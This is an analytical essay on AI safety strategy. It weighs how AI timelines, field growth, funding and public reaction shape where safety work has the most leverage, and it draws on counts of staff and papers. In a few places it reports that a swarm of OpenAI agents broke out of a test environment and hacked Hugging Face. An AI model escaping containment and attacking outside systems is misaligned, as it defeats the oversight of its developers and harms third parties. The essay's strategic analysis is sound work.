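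The share also depends on the kind of work. A technical result that nobody builds on is close to the first model, while a training programme whose graduates train others is close to the second. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people should design it to do so. So the case for preparing for later AI supports building the field much more than doing research in 2026 on the AI systems of 2045.

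### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. It considers only their leverage, not their probability.

If the milestone comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches it. Progress afterwards is fast because it comes mostly from better software. Governments have not invested much in safety research or signed binding agreements, and the safety community has plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time.

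By 2035, the US is still the more likely leader, but China has a substantial chance. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. People and institutions have had years to get used to AI, and takeoff is probably slower. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had nearly two more decades to gather resources and improve its understanding, though it may not have good opportunities to use them if the field is crowded or the important decisions are made in China.

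The note distinguishes two ways of improving the long-term future. People can reduce the risk that AI takes over, or they can make the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of reducing the risk depends on how good a future without AI takeover would be, and the value of improving that future depends on how likely humanity is to avoid a takeover. Most discussions of timelines cover only when people can reduce the risk most, which leaves out both factors.

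Growth favours preparing for later AI because it lets the safety community build up money, people and knowledge before the critical period. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and thinks a similar pace could continue for 10 or 20 years. At those rates, the community would be 2 to 6 times its 2027 size in 2035, and 6 to 56 times in 2045. The higher rate excludes $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. With that money included, committed funds had appeared to grow by 37% a year. Forethought acknowledges that a movement can fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its resources, and suggests assuming a lower growth rate to account for this.

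But other people's resources grow as well. If AI comes later, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have had longer to notice the risk, and may deal with it adequately without the community's help. Under logarithmic returns, a group's leverage depends on its share of total effort. If the community grew by 15% a year and total safety effort by 21%, the community's share would fall by a third between 2027 and 2035. Growth in the community's resources therefore favours preparing for later AI only if everyone else's resources grow more slowly, or if larger resources make possible something that smaller ones could not.

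#### The threshold of 30 to 50%

To compare the value of avoiding a takeover at each date, Mia and Will at Forethought each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. For simplicity, they assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible, and that any one of four failures would probably rule those out. They estimated each probability assuming that AI had not taken over and that the failures above it in the table had not happened.

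| Condition | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with each other | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
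| Value of the future, as stated | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

On Mia's numbers, the future is worth about 29% more if the milestone comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and on Will's it is worth about 54% more. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The future is also worth more if the milestone comes in 2035 than in 2045, by 93% on Mia's numbers and 58% on Will's. However, the 93% assumes that Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.14. They multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

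Forethought says the future is worth less in the 2027 scenario mainly because the risk of extreme concentration of power is greater. In the table, most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two conditions. If those were the same at both dates, the 2035 future would be worth only about 4 to 6% more. Weaker forms of concentrated power account for part of the difference in values, which fits the note's explanation, but the estimates for the last two conditions deserve the least trust. Mia calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure of his for the last one.

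At 21% a year, a field's total work multiplies by 4.6 between 2027 and 2035. If none of that growth were self-fed, extra work would reduce risk 4.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario, well above a threshold of 1.5. The advantage would fall below 1.3 to 1.5 only if roughly three-quarters or more of the growth were self-fed. This calculation holds everything except total effort constant, but it suggests that the quality of the future would decide the question only for someone who already thinks the field mostly drives its own growth.

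#### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should aim at the early end of that range, and funders at the late end, nearer 2035. If automation comes soon, the field will probably run short of skilled people before it runs short of money. Funders can also use large sums more easily if they have more time, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for AI workers.

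For people trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover, the note tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios more than ten years away, such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover on longer timelines, because it will have invested more in safety, learned more and had more warning. However, today's AI systems may be unusually safe, because training on human writing gives them a good understanding of human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. It is also unclear whether people will be better able to improve the future by then. They will understand the problems better in 2045, but the safety community now has close connections to the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

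Mia and Will don't put much weight on their numbers. They had expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic, but hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China would be to dominate if AI came later. They now think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future look best. They consider the calculation less important than the idea that the comparison has to include the value of the surviving future.

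One reader of the note objected that it hardly explains why the US would lose its lead. Ord's essay suggests two ways this could happen by 2035. American export controls might push China to build its own chip industry, which it would have had 13 years to improve, or China might invade Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Both are possible, but neither justifies much confidence about who will lead in 2045.

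### Ord's case for a portfolio

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date, and that they are often less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord doesn't try to identify the date with the most leverage.

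Ord then asks how much value a slow project loses because AI may arrive before it is finished. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value. He once worried that AI was too close for him to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now counts it among the best things he has done. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

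This calculation depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps only half its value. The successful projects are also a biased sample. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. Few organisations grow like that, and a person choosing a career now can't know whether theirs will.

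Ord also warns that long timelines would bring a different world as well as more time to prepare. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, different core technology and double-digit unemployment caused by AI. People who work on AI risk might also have lost much of their influence because the changes they warned about had not come for years. Past work would then have reduced later work, the opposite of what the second model assumes. He therefore advises the field to be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world, and to avoid statements that would discredit it if AI took a long time.

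He concludes that the field as a whole should spread its work across the dates when AI might arrive. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for AI that arrives early, while the people most concerned about AI may do too little work that needs five or more years to produce results. In the interview with Wiblin, he agreed that short-timeline work has special advantages, such as targeting the period when society is least prepared, but he rejected advising everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two.

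A portfolio for the field doesn't require each person to divide their time. One person's work has too little effect to change the field's balance between possible AI arrival dates, so they should work wherever they can add the most. Someone with a senior job at an AI company might concentrate on the next two years while a student prepares for the late 2030s, even if they agree about the forecast. But people need to know how the field currently divides its work, and Ord says this is hard to find out.

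### Spending now or saving

Unlike working time, money can be saved for later. A funder who expects AI to come late could invest for a decade and then spend a larger sum with a better idea of what is useful. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* recommends saving for some kinds of giving, but its author acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

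Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more complicated model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money the community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over the people developing AI. Unspent money earns interest.

Their best guesses about how the world works include several reasons not to wait:

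- Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research in that year, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. A funder who saves everything for a final burst therefore gets little for it. Ten times the research budget buys only twice the research.
- Influence wears off, with half of it gone in under three years, while research loses about 3% of its value a year.
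- Influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. A dollar in 2022 bought about 60% of what it had in 2015, and would eventually buy 2%.

In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance of success if it does, with a 2% yearly discount to account for other disasters and for research that makes the funder's own unnecessary. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total across all years.

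In most cases, the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. With a median AGI date of 2030, the funder should spend about 25% a year if safety is easy and 35% if it is hard. With a median of 2050, the funder should spend about 15% if safety is easy and 5 to 6.5% if it is hard. The funder should therefore spend faster on a hard problem than on an easy one when time is short, but slower when there is time to save for the steep part of the curve.

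The best plan was generally only 5 to 15% better than spending just the interest. In the model, the best plan was sometimes to save for late AI, even when AGI would probably come early. This happened when success was unlikely at first but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other risks were low, and influence either stayed fairly cheap or didn't matter much.

Cook and Corlouer published their model on 24 October 2022, less than three weeks before the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to effective altruism, $17 billion was the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The model assumes that money grows at a steady rate, with no chance of losing half of it at once, so it may understate the risk of waiting.

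The model's treatment of outside growth is a larger problem. All growth in the model is proportional to the money and research the funder already has, and research by anyone else enters only as a rough adjustment. The modellers considered this probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI to come late. If AI does come late and outsiders do most of the research by 2045, the funder's spending schedule may hardly matter.

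#### When there are several funders

The model assumes that a single funder controls all the money, so finding the best plan is an optimisation problem. A reviewer objected that a funder who controls only part of the money must also predict what the others will do and how they will respond, which makes it a problem in game theory. The assumption may still be a fair approximation, since most people who fund AI safety share the goal of preventing a catastrophe. The reviewer also thought the model contained mistakes serious enough to make its exact figures unreliable.

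The economist Philip Trammell has studied the game more generally. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he pointed out that funders who value the future differently have to consider how their own spending affects others' spending. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he found that in the simplest cases patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funder can spend everything now because someone else will pay for later work, and the patient one saves because present work already has funding. Trammell's funders differ in patience, but a difference in timelines should have a similar effect, because a funder who expects AI soon has less reason to value money available in 2040.

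A donor who expects others to give later therefore has a reason to give early. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) applies this to Anthropic, where many employees are sympathetic to effective altruism and may become rich if the company sells shares to the public. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 to give could give all of it now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% if given now, or next year's by 1% if given then.

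This example depends on what limits the charity. If it can expand only so fast, each year's money has its own diminishing returns, and the extra $100,000 does more good now. If only the total by a deadline several years away matters, the charity gets $11.2 million either way, so the timing makes no difference unless AI could arrive before next year's money does. The same reason for favouring early scenarios applies to researchers' time.

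The expected money may also come late or not at all. The essay notes that Anthropic could fail, the sale of shares could take a long time, and its employees might prefer other causes. In a separate discussion of how much the employees would give, one person thought their donations would come sooner than others assumed, because many of them expect AI soon. That would leave less of a gap for early donors to fill.

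Giving early is also different from preparing for early AI. A funder who spends in 2026 on an organisation that will do most of its work in 2035 would follow both Cook and Corlouer's advice to spend faster and Forethought's advice to focus on later scenarios. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* especially recommends donations that help organisations prepare to use more money later. Its author regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, before a much larger funder began supporting it.

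## The case that safety resources follow AI progress, not the calendar

The calculations so far assume that safety effort grows by some percentage every year, regardless of what AI systems can do. But governments usually found safety institutes in response to something AI has done, and a student may decide to work on safety after using a chatbot. If most growth happens this way, a world where transformative AI arrives in 2031 gets much of the same surge in resources as one where it arrives in 2046.

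This view is mostly implicit in the literature. An early hint appears in the comments on Ord's 2014 essay, where a reader noted that early workers do a larger share of the total work if the field is growing. Another commenter replied that growth caused by earlier safety work differs from growth that comes with time or general AI progress. This commenter grouped time and AI progress together, but they have different implications if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt was also thinking of growth over time when he expected the problem to receive more work if AI comes late.

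*Slowing AI* comes closer to the progress-driven view. It lists what will be different in "crunch time", the period shortly before companies deploy the critical AI systems. Governments will be trying to act, and the safety field will be larger, more crowded and perhaps more influential. Nothing on the list depends on the year, so it applies whether crunch time comes in 2029 or 2044. But the post adds that many of these differences depend on whether people realise that deployment is near.

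A more explicit version appeared after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This version compares safety effort to a room with a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety work, and that work prevents failures until the worry fades. As AI becomes more capable and harder to control, keeping failures down takes more work, so the level at which effort settles keeps rising.

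If this is right, some safety work achieves little no matter when it is done, because preventing an embarrassing incident may also prevent the spending that the incident would have prompted. Research on how to verify an international treaty doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't affect how many failures people see.

### Four times the effort instead of 28

Suppose that the effort in any year depends only on how far AI has come on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (transformative AI), and that AI moves along the scale at a steady pace. A 20-year world then passes through the same stages as a 5-year world and spends four times as long at each. If e(u) is the yearly effort when AI has reached point u, and T is the number of years until arrival, total effort is:

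r = T × (the average of e(u) between u = 0 and u = 1)

The average is the same in both worlds, so the 20-year world gets 20/5 = 4 times the effort of the 5-year world.

For example, a field that grows exponentially from 500 people to 5,000 by the time AI arrives has about 1,950 people on average. It does about 9,800 researcher-years of work if AI arrives in 5 years and about 39,100 if AI arrives in 20. If the field grew to 50,000 people instead, both totals would be larger, but the 20-year total would still be four times the 5-year total.

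Calendar growth gave a ratio of 28 at 21% a year and 970 at 57%. If resources follow AI progress, the ratio is 4, the same as for a field that never grew. The field's expected growth then gives no extra reason to favour early scenarios. The late world still gets more effort, but only because it lasts longer.

Under logarithmic returns, a ratio of 4 means that someone choosing between these two worlds should aim at the early one if its probability is above 20%. With a ratio of 28, the threshold is about 3%. Someone who gives the 5-year world a 10% chance should therefore aim at the late world if the ratio is 4 and the early world if it is 28. At 25%, both ratios favor early work, but its advantage is much smaller if resources follow progress. Putting 4 into Cotton-Barratt's formula in place of his colleagues' median guess of 10 makes work on the early problem about 1.3 times as valuable as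 work on the late one, down from 3.3, which is close to a tie given how rough the other guesses are.

The ratio of 4 depends on AI progressing steadily. Suppose instead that AI stalls near today's level for 15 years and then covers the remaining distance in five. The field does 7,500 researcher-years of work during the stall, followed by the same 9,800 as in the 5-year world. The late world then gets only 1.8 times as much effort as the early one.

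If the stall comes late instead, when AI is just short of transformative and 5,000 people already work on safety, those 15 years add 75,000 researcher-years and the ratio is 8.7. The ratio is lower if people lose interest during the stall because the danger hasn't arrived.

### Mixed growth and slow responses

Some resources probably grow every year regardless of AI progress. A training programme, for example, may produce graduates every year whether or not AI is in the news. Suppose one part of the field's effort grows steadily by 21% a year and the rest follows AI progress. The ratio for the whole field is then an average of 28 and 4, weighted by each part's share of effort in the 5-year world. If each part supplies half, the ratio is 16. If the steadily growing part supplies a quarter, the ratio is about 10, the same as the median guess in 2015. Even a tenth would raise it from 4 to about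 6.

A delay between alarm and useful work also widens the gap. Governments have to agree on budgets, and new researchers need training. If that takes three years, how much work people do in any year depends on how impressive AI was three years earlier. The table shows the effect of this delay if yearly effort would otherwise rise tenfold or a hundredfold between now and the arrival of transformative AI.

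| Delay | Effort in the 20-year world relative to the 5-year world, tenfold rise | The same, hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 3 years | 8.9 | 25 |
| 5 years | 9.0 | 28 |

If AI arrives in 20 years, a three-year delay in getting new people still leaves time for most of the surge. If it arrives in five, the field will still be responding to what AI could do in the second year. With a large surge and a three-year delay, the gap between the two scenarios is almost as wide as with 21% calendar growth. So someone who thinks attention will follow AI progress can still favour early scenarios, provided they also think attention takes years to become useful.

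The delay may not be the same in both worlds. If takeoff is slower in late worlds, as Forethought expects, governments and other institutions would have more time to mobilise resources after it begins. That would add to the late world's advantage in total effort.

The useful period could also end before AI arrives. *The date of AI Takeover* describes worlds where people lose their chance to prevent a takeover well before it happens. In one of them, AI makes so much money that political opposition to slowing it down becomes too strong. In the example of a tenfold rise with no delay, the final year supplies 41% of all the effort in the 5-year world but only 12% in the 20-year world. If work in that year comes too late to matter, the ratio rises from 4 to 6.

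### The argument that no alarm will sound

People can only react to AI progress if they recognise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make everyone agree in time that AGI was close.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when they started coughing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He argues that everyone tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it,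 so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expected many signs that AI was getting close, but none that would make people agree it was time to act. Even the people closest to a technology can be badly wrong about when it will arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew a powered plane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

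Signs of progress are also easy to explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

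He concluded that people should not wait for agreement before starting work. If everyone came to agree that AGI was imminent, AI alignment would no longer be neglected, and those who had waited would be "sadly late to help". This prediction is close to the progress-driven view because it assumes that resources would increase greatly once people were convinced, though he didn't expect them to be convinced in time.

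Grace (2021) doubted that society needs an alarm at all, since people often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. She argued that concern usually builds as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. The fear of looking frightened slows this process but doesn't stop it. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, another posting of her essay, replied that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, and gave the international response to Covid as a counterexample.

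Grace's account would be enough for the progress-driven model, which requires resources to rise with AI progress even if not everyone agrees. But the "slower ratcheting" of concern she describes takes time, so part of the response would come too late in the 5-year world.

### What people did in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, prominent researchers signed two widely reported open letters about the risks of AI, and in November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes. It took about a year to get from a popular product to new public bodies, which is fast enough to help even if advanced AI arrives in five years.

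An institute is a larger commitment than a letter, since somebody has to fund and staff it. But Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, told Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that these institutes have struggled to keep staff. The letters also provoked a backlash from critics who complained that talk of extinction distracted people from the harms AI was already doing. Some suspected that the distraction was deliberate.

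It's also hard to say how much of the 2023 response was due to AI progress alone. Researchers had been writing about the danger for years, so officials who became worried had people to consult and hire. Without that earlier work, the response to ChatGPT might have been much slower or less useful. Some of the growth that seems to come from AI progress therefore comes partly from earlier safety work.

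The Hugging Face attack is a different kind of evidence. It was very much like the example of a warning shot in *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, which is an AI trying to break out of a lab. The paper distinguishes a warning shot, an event that reveals the danger, from a fire alarm, an achievement that people widely agree means AGI is near. Its example of a possible fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, yet forecasts for AGI still differ by decades.

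People responded quickly, at least in words:

- **The employees' letter.** According to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account of the movement, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July urging the White House to slow their companies down. This was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. People who build AI systems have unusually good information about them, and they took some professional risk by signing. But a signature doesn't move anyone into safety work or pay for any. The employees may also have been reacting to what they saw at work over many months, so the letter isn't clear evidence of what one attack can do.
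- **The White House accord.** On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which, the Associated Press reported, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditors and committees would take money and staff if the companies follow through. The accord is voluntary, however, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The clearest commitment of money came eight months before the attack, when Coefficient Giving awarded a $36 million grant to one of the groups that later investigated it. This fits a model with a delay, in which the people who can help right after a warning are those who already had funding.

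The attack could still lead to larger commitments. Companies now have stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety and security, because another incident could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Less than three months passed between the attack and the accord, too little time to train many new researchers. People who saw the headlines may also not have understood how serious the attack was. A man who lobbies politicians in Germany found that many were shocked when he explained it to them in detail.

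So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no single event would settle the argument. But people have committed resources anyway. A philanthropist can make a large grant, and a government can set up an institute, while most AI researchers remain unconvinced. It is unclear whether they can commit enough this way. A binding treaty or a long pause would need much wider agreement, and nothing in the response to the attack shows that this is close.

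If the wider public always ignored AI safety, less safety work would be done in late worlds as well as early ones. Suppose the field stayed at 500 people until transformative AI arrived. It would do 2,500 researcher-years of work in the 5-year world instead of 9,800, and 10,000 in the 20-year world instead of 39,100. Under logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year would then be worth almost four times as much in both worlds, so it would still be worth four times as much in the 5-year world as in the 20-year world. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to start work now, but it is a reason to aim that work at early scenarios only if the existing field keeps growing through its own recruitment while everyone else ignores the problem.

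### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Money for safety can follow AI progress even if nobody becomes more worried, because many of the people likely to give it own shares in AI companies. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that OpenAI and Anthropic would generate about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. About $220 billion of this was the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. The other $150 billion or so would come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and from its employees, whose donations the company matches.

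If donors spent 10% of these assets a year, they would give away about $37 billion. Berger put the figure at roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

The estimate depends heavily on share prices. Every $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation changes the value of the foundation's stake by $26 billion. The Anthropic founders' pledge covers about a tenth of the company, so it was worth about $38 billion at the February valuation of $380 billion and would be worth about $85 billion at $850 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that giving in Ransohoff's model could reach almost $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. To reach $100 billion, donors would have to spend about 13.5% of the doubled assets each year. If valuations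 halved and donors spent 5% a year, they would give away only about $9 billion a year.

The assumed rate of spending also looks high for now. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than half a percent of its $220 billion stake. It may spend faster once it can sell shares more easily, but the size of its endowment doesn't guarantee that it will.

Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has hired a specialist to lead its work on using AI against disease, and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), who runs a job-training charity, asks how much of the new wealth will reach the people who need it most. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by a philanthropy adviser, is sceptical of the whole prediction. It recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's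 donations, and expects this wave to be less transformative than people think.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, but the money from Anthropic depends on individuals keeping their word, since the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Most of the shares are also hard to sell until the companies list on a stock exchange. SpaceX's listing in the summer of 2026 created an estimated 4,400 millionaires, but at the start of September Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings were still only plans, which Smith expected them to carry out later in the year. An Anthropic employee had warned in the spring that preparing for a listing is not the same as deciding to have one, and that people should be very careful about making career decisions that depend on it. In the months before FTX collapsed, many people made a similar mistake by leaving their jobs to start AI safety organisations, expecting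 its money to last.

TNW warns that if AI share prices fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will shrink just as the case for scrutiny becomes stronger. That would be true if a serious AI accident caused the fall. If slower progress caused it, the money would shrink when there was more time to prepare, as it does in the progress-driven model.

The timing of share sales could therefore matter a great deal in late scenarios. If donors still hold mostly AI shares when progress stalls, a late world could have less safety money for years than there is today. If they have sold by then and invested elsewhere, the money will outlast the boom. A $100 billion endowment that earned 5% a year after inflation could spend $5 billion a year indefinitely. AI progress would have created that money, but the annual spending would no longer depend on what AI did next.

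## How fast safety staff and funding have grown

The growth rates of 21% and 30% a year used in the earlier calculations come from a single count of the field, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people were working on AI safety that year, up from about 400 in his first count, in 2022. He measured full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, up from 300. The other 500 mostly worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. He also fitted curves to yearly figures going back to 2010, which gave growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest.

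### How the count works

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and used each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people worked on safety there. This gave him figures only for 2025, so he assumed that each organisation had been the same size since it was founded. For example, his series includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year the company started. The series has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but one reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

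Counting organisations at their present size in earlier years leaves out their hiring since then, which makes growth look too slow. McAleese's published table, added up on this assumption of his, gives 386 technical staff in 2022 and 604 in 2025, or growth of only 16% a year. If every organisation instead began with one person and grew in a straight line to its present size, as he assumed in his 2022 post, the same table gives about 160 people in 2022 and growth of 56% a year. That is probably too fast, since he counted about 300 people at the time. Growth from 300 to 604 is 26% a year.

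The two totals, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply that the field grew 40% a year, but some of that apparent growth comes from a more complete list of organisations. McAleese's 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, while his 2025 list has 39 that already existed in 2022. The 2022 total did include some of the people at the other 19, because it added about 80 people for academics, independent researchers and others.

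This problem is worse in the non-technical count, which grew fivefold in three years, or 71% a year. Some of that growth is real, since the European AI Office, which McAleese credits with 50 people, did not exist in 2022. But he counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in 2025, compared with about 4 in 2022, a figure he settled on after readers objected to a higher one. A member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work. If so, the centre's relevant staff has barely grown, and nearly all of the increase in its count comes from a change in who was counted.

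The 30% figure is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's finding that a straight line fits the non-technical numbers well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth keeps falling and can't stay at 30% for long. The earlier table projected 30% annual growth over two decades, so it assumed the faster pattern, exponential growth.

### Safety staff at the large AI companies

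McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers found these numbers surprisingly low, and one thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese had counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). He accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

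In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gave a larger figure. The AI companies had declined to tell its columnist, Parmy Olson, how many safety staff they had, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese's two lists have 105 people at the first three companies and nobody at xAI.

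Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included security staff, temporary fellows, bug bounty hunters, and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, and Anthropic said that all its key teams worked on reducing risks. None offered a better number. They have an obvious reason to prefer a high one, but outsiders can't check how much time employees who develop models spend on safety, and the companies may not know either.

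Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises his estimates upward. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that same year was over 100. The reader suggested that the true total might still be 50 to 100% higher than his count. As McAleese replied, the change in method explains part of the revision, but so does the longer list.

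Undercounting affects the argument about timelines only if the share of people missed has changed over time. If the field has always been twice as large as McAleese estimates, total effort doubles whether timelines are short or long, and the ratio between the two stays the same. But the missed share may well have grown at the AI companies, which have hired very quickly since 2022, so the true growth rate could be higher than in either of McAleese's counts.

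No comparable total for 2026 has appeared. A review of the field's hiring needs that spring listed a reliable headcount among the things its author wanted someone to publish.

### Papers and fellowships

Publications have grown much faster than staff. For a public database, a language model checked the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, to identify those about the safety of advanced AI.

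| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of papers rose more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. The difference arose because most of the new papers come from people outside the organisations he counted, not because safety researchers became eight times as productive. Five of the nine papers from 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the database's makers could read in full. Their method misses some links, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

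University researchers with no visible tie to the safety community now publish most of the field's conference papers, which is some of the better evidence on whether the field's earlier growth caused its later growth. It looks more like outside growth than the result of earlier recruitment, though earlier safety work may have given these researchers the idea. The database has 457 papers on training models to behave as intended, which companies would want anyway because it improves their products. It has only nine on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. So total effort may be growing very fast on problems that are profitable to solve and much more slowly on others.

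Fellowship applications indicate how many people are trying to enter AI safety. MATS, which calls itself the largest research fellowship in the field, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be fellows were growing by 80% a year and those from would-be mentors by 120%, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by 25%.

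The 25% is consistent with McAleese's numbers, but both may rest on the same evidence. Kidd's post links to McAleese's count, and Kidd supplied some of the data on organisations in that count.

Applications to MATS have grown unevenly. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), five successive cohorts drew 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications. With two cohorts a year, the rise from the first to the last is about 37% a year. The last of these cohorts, in summer 2026, had about 120 places, so roughly one applicant in eighteen got in.

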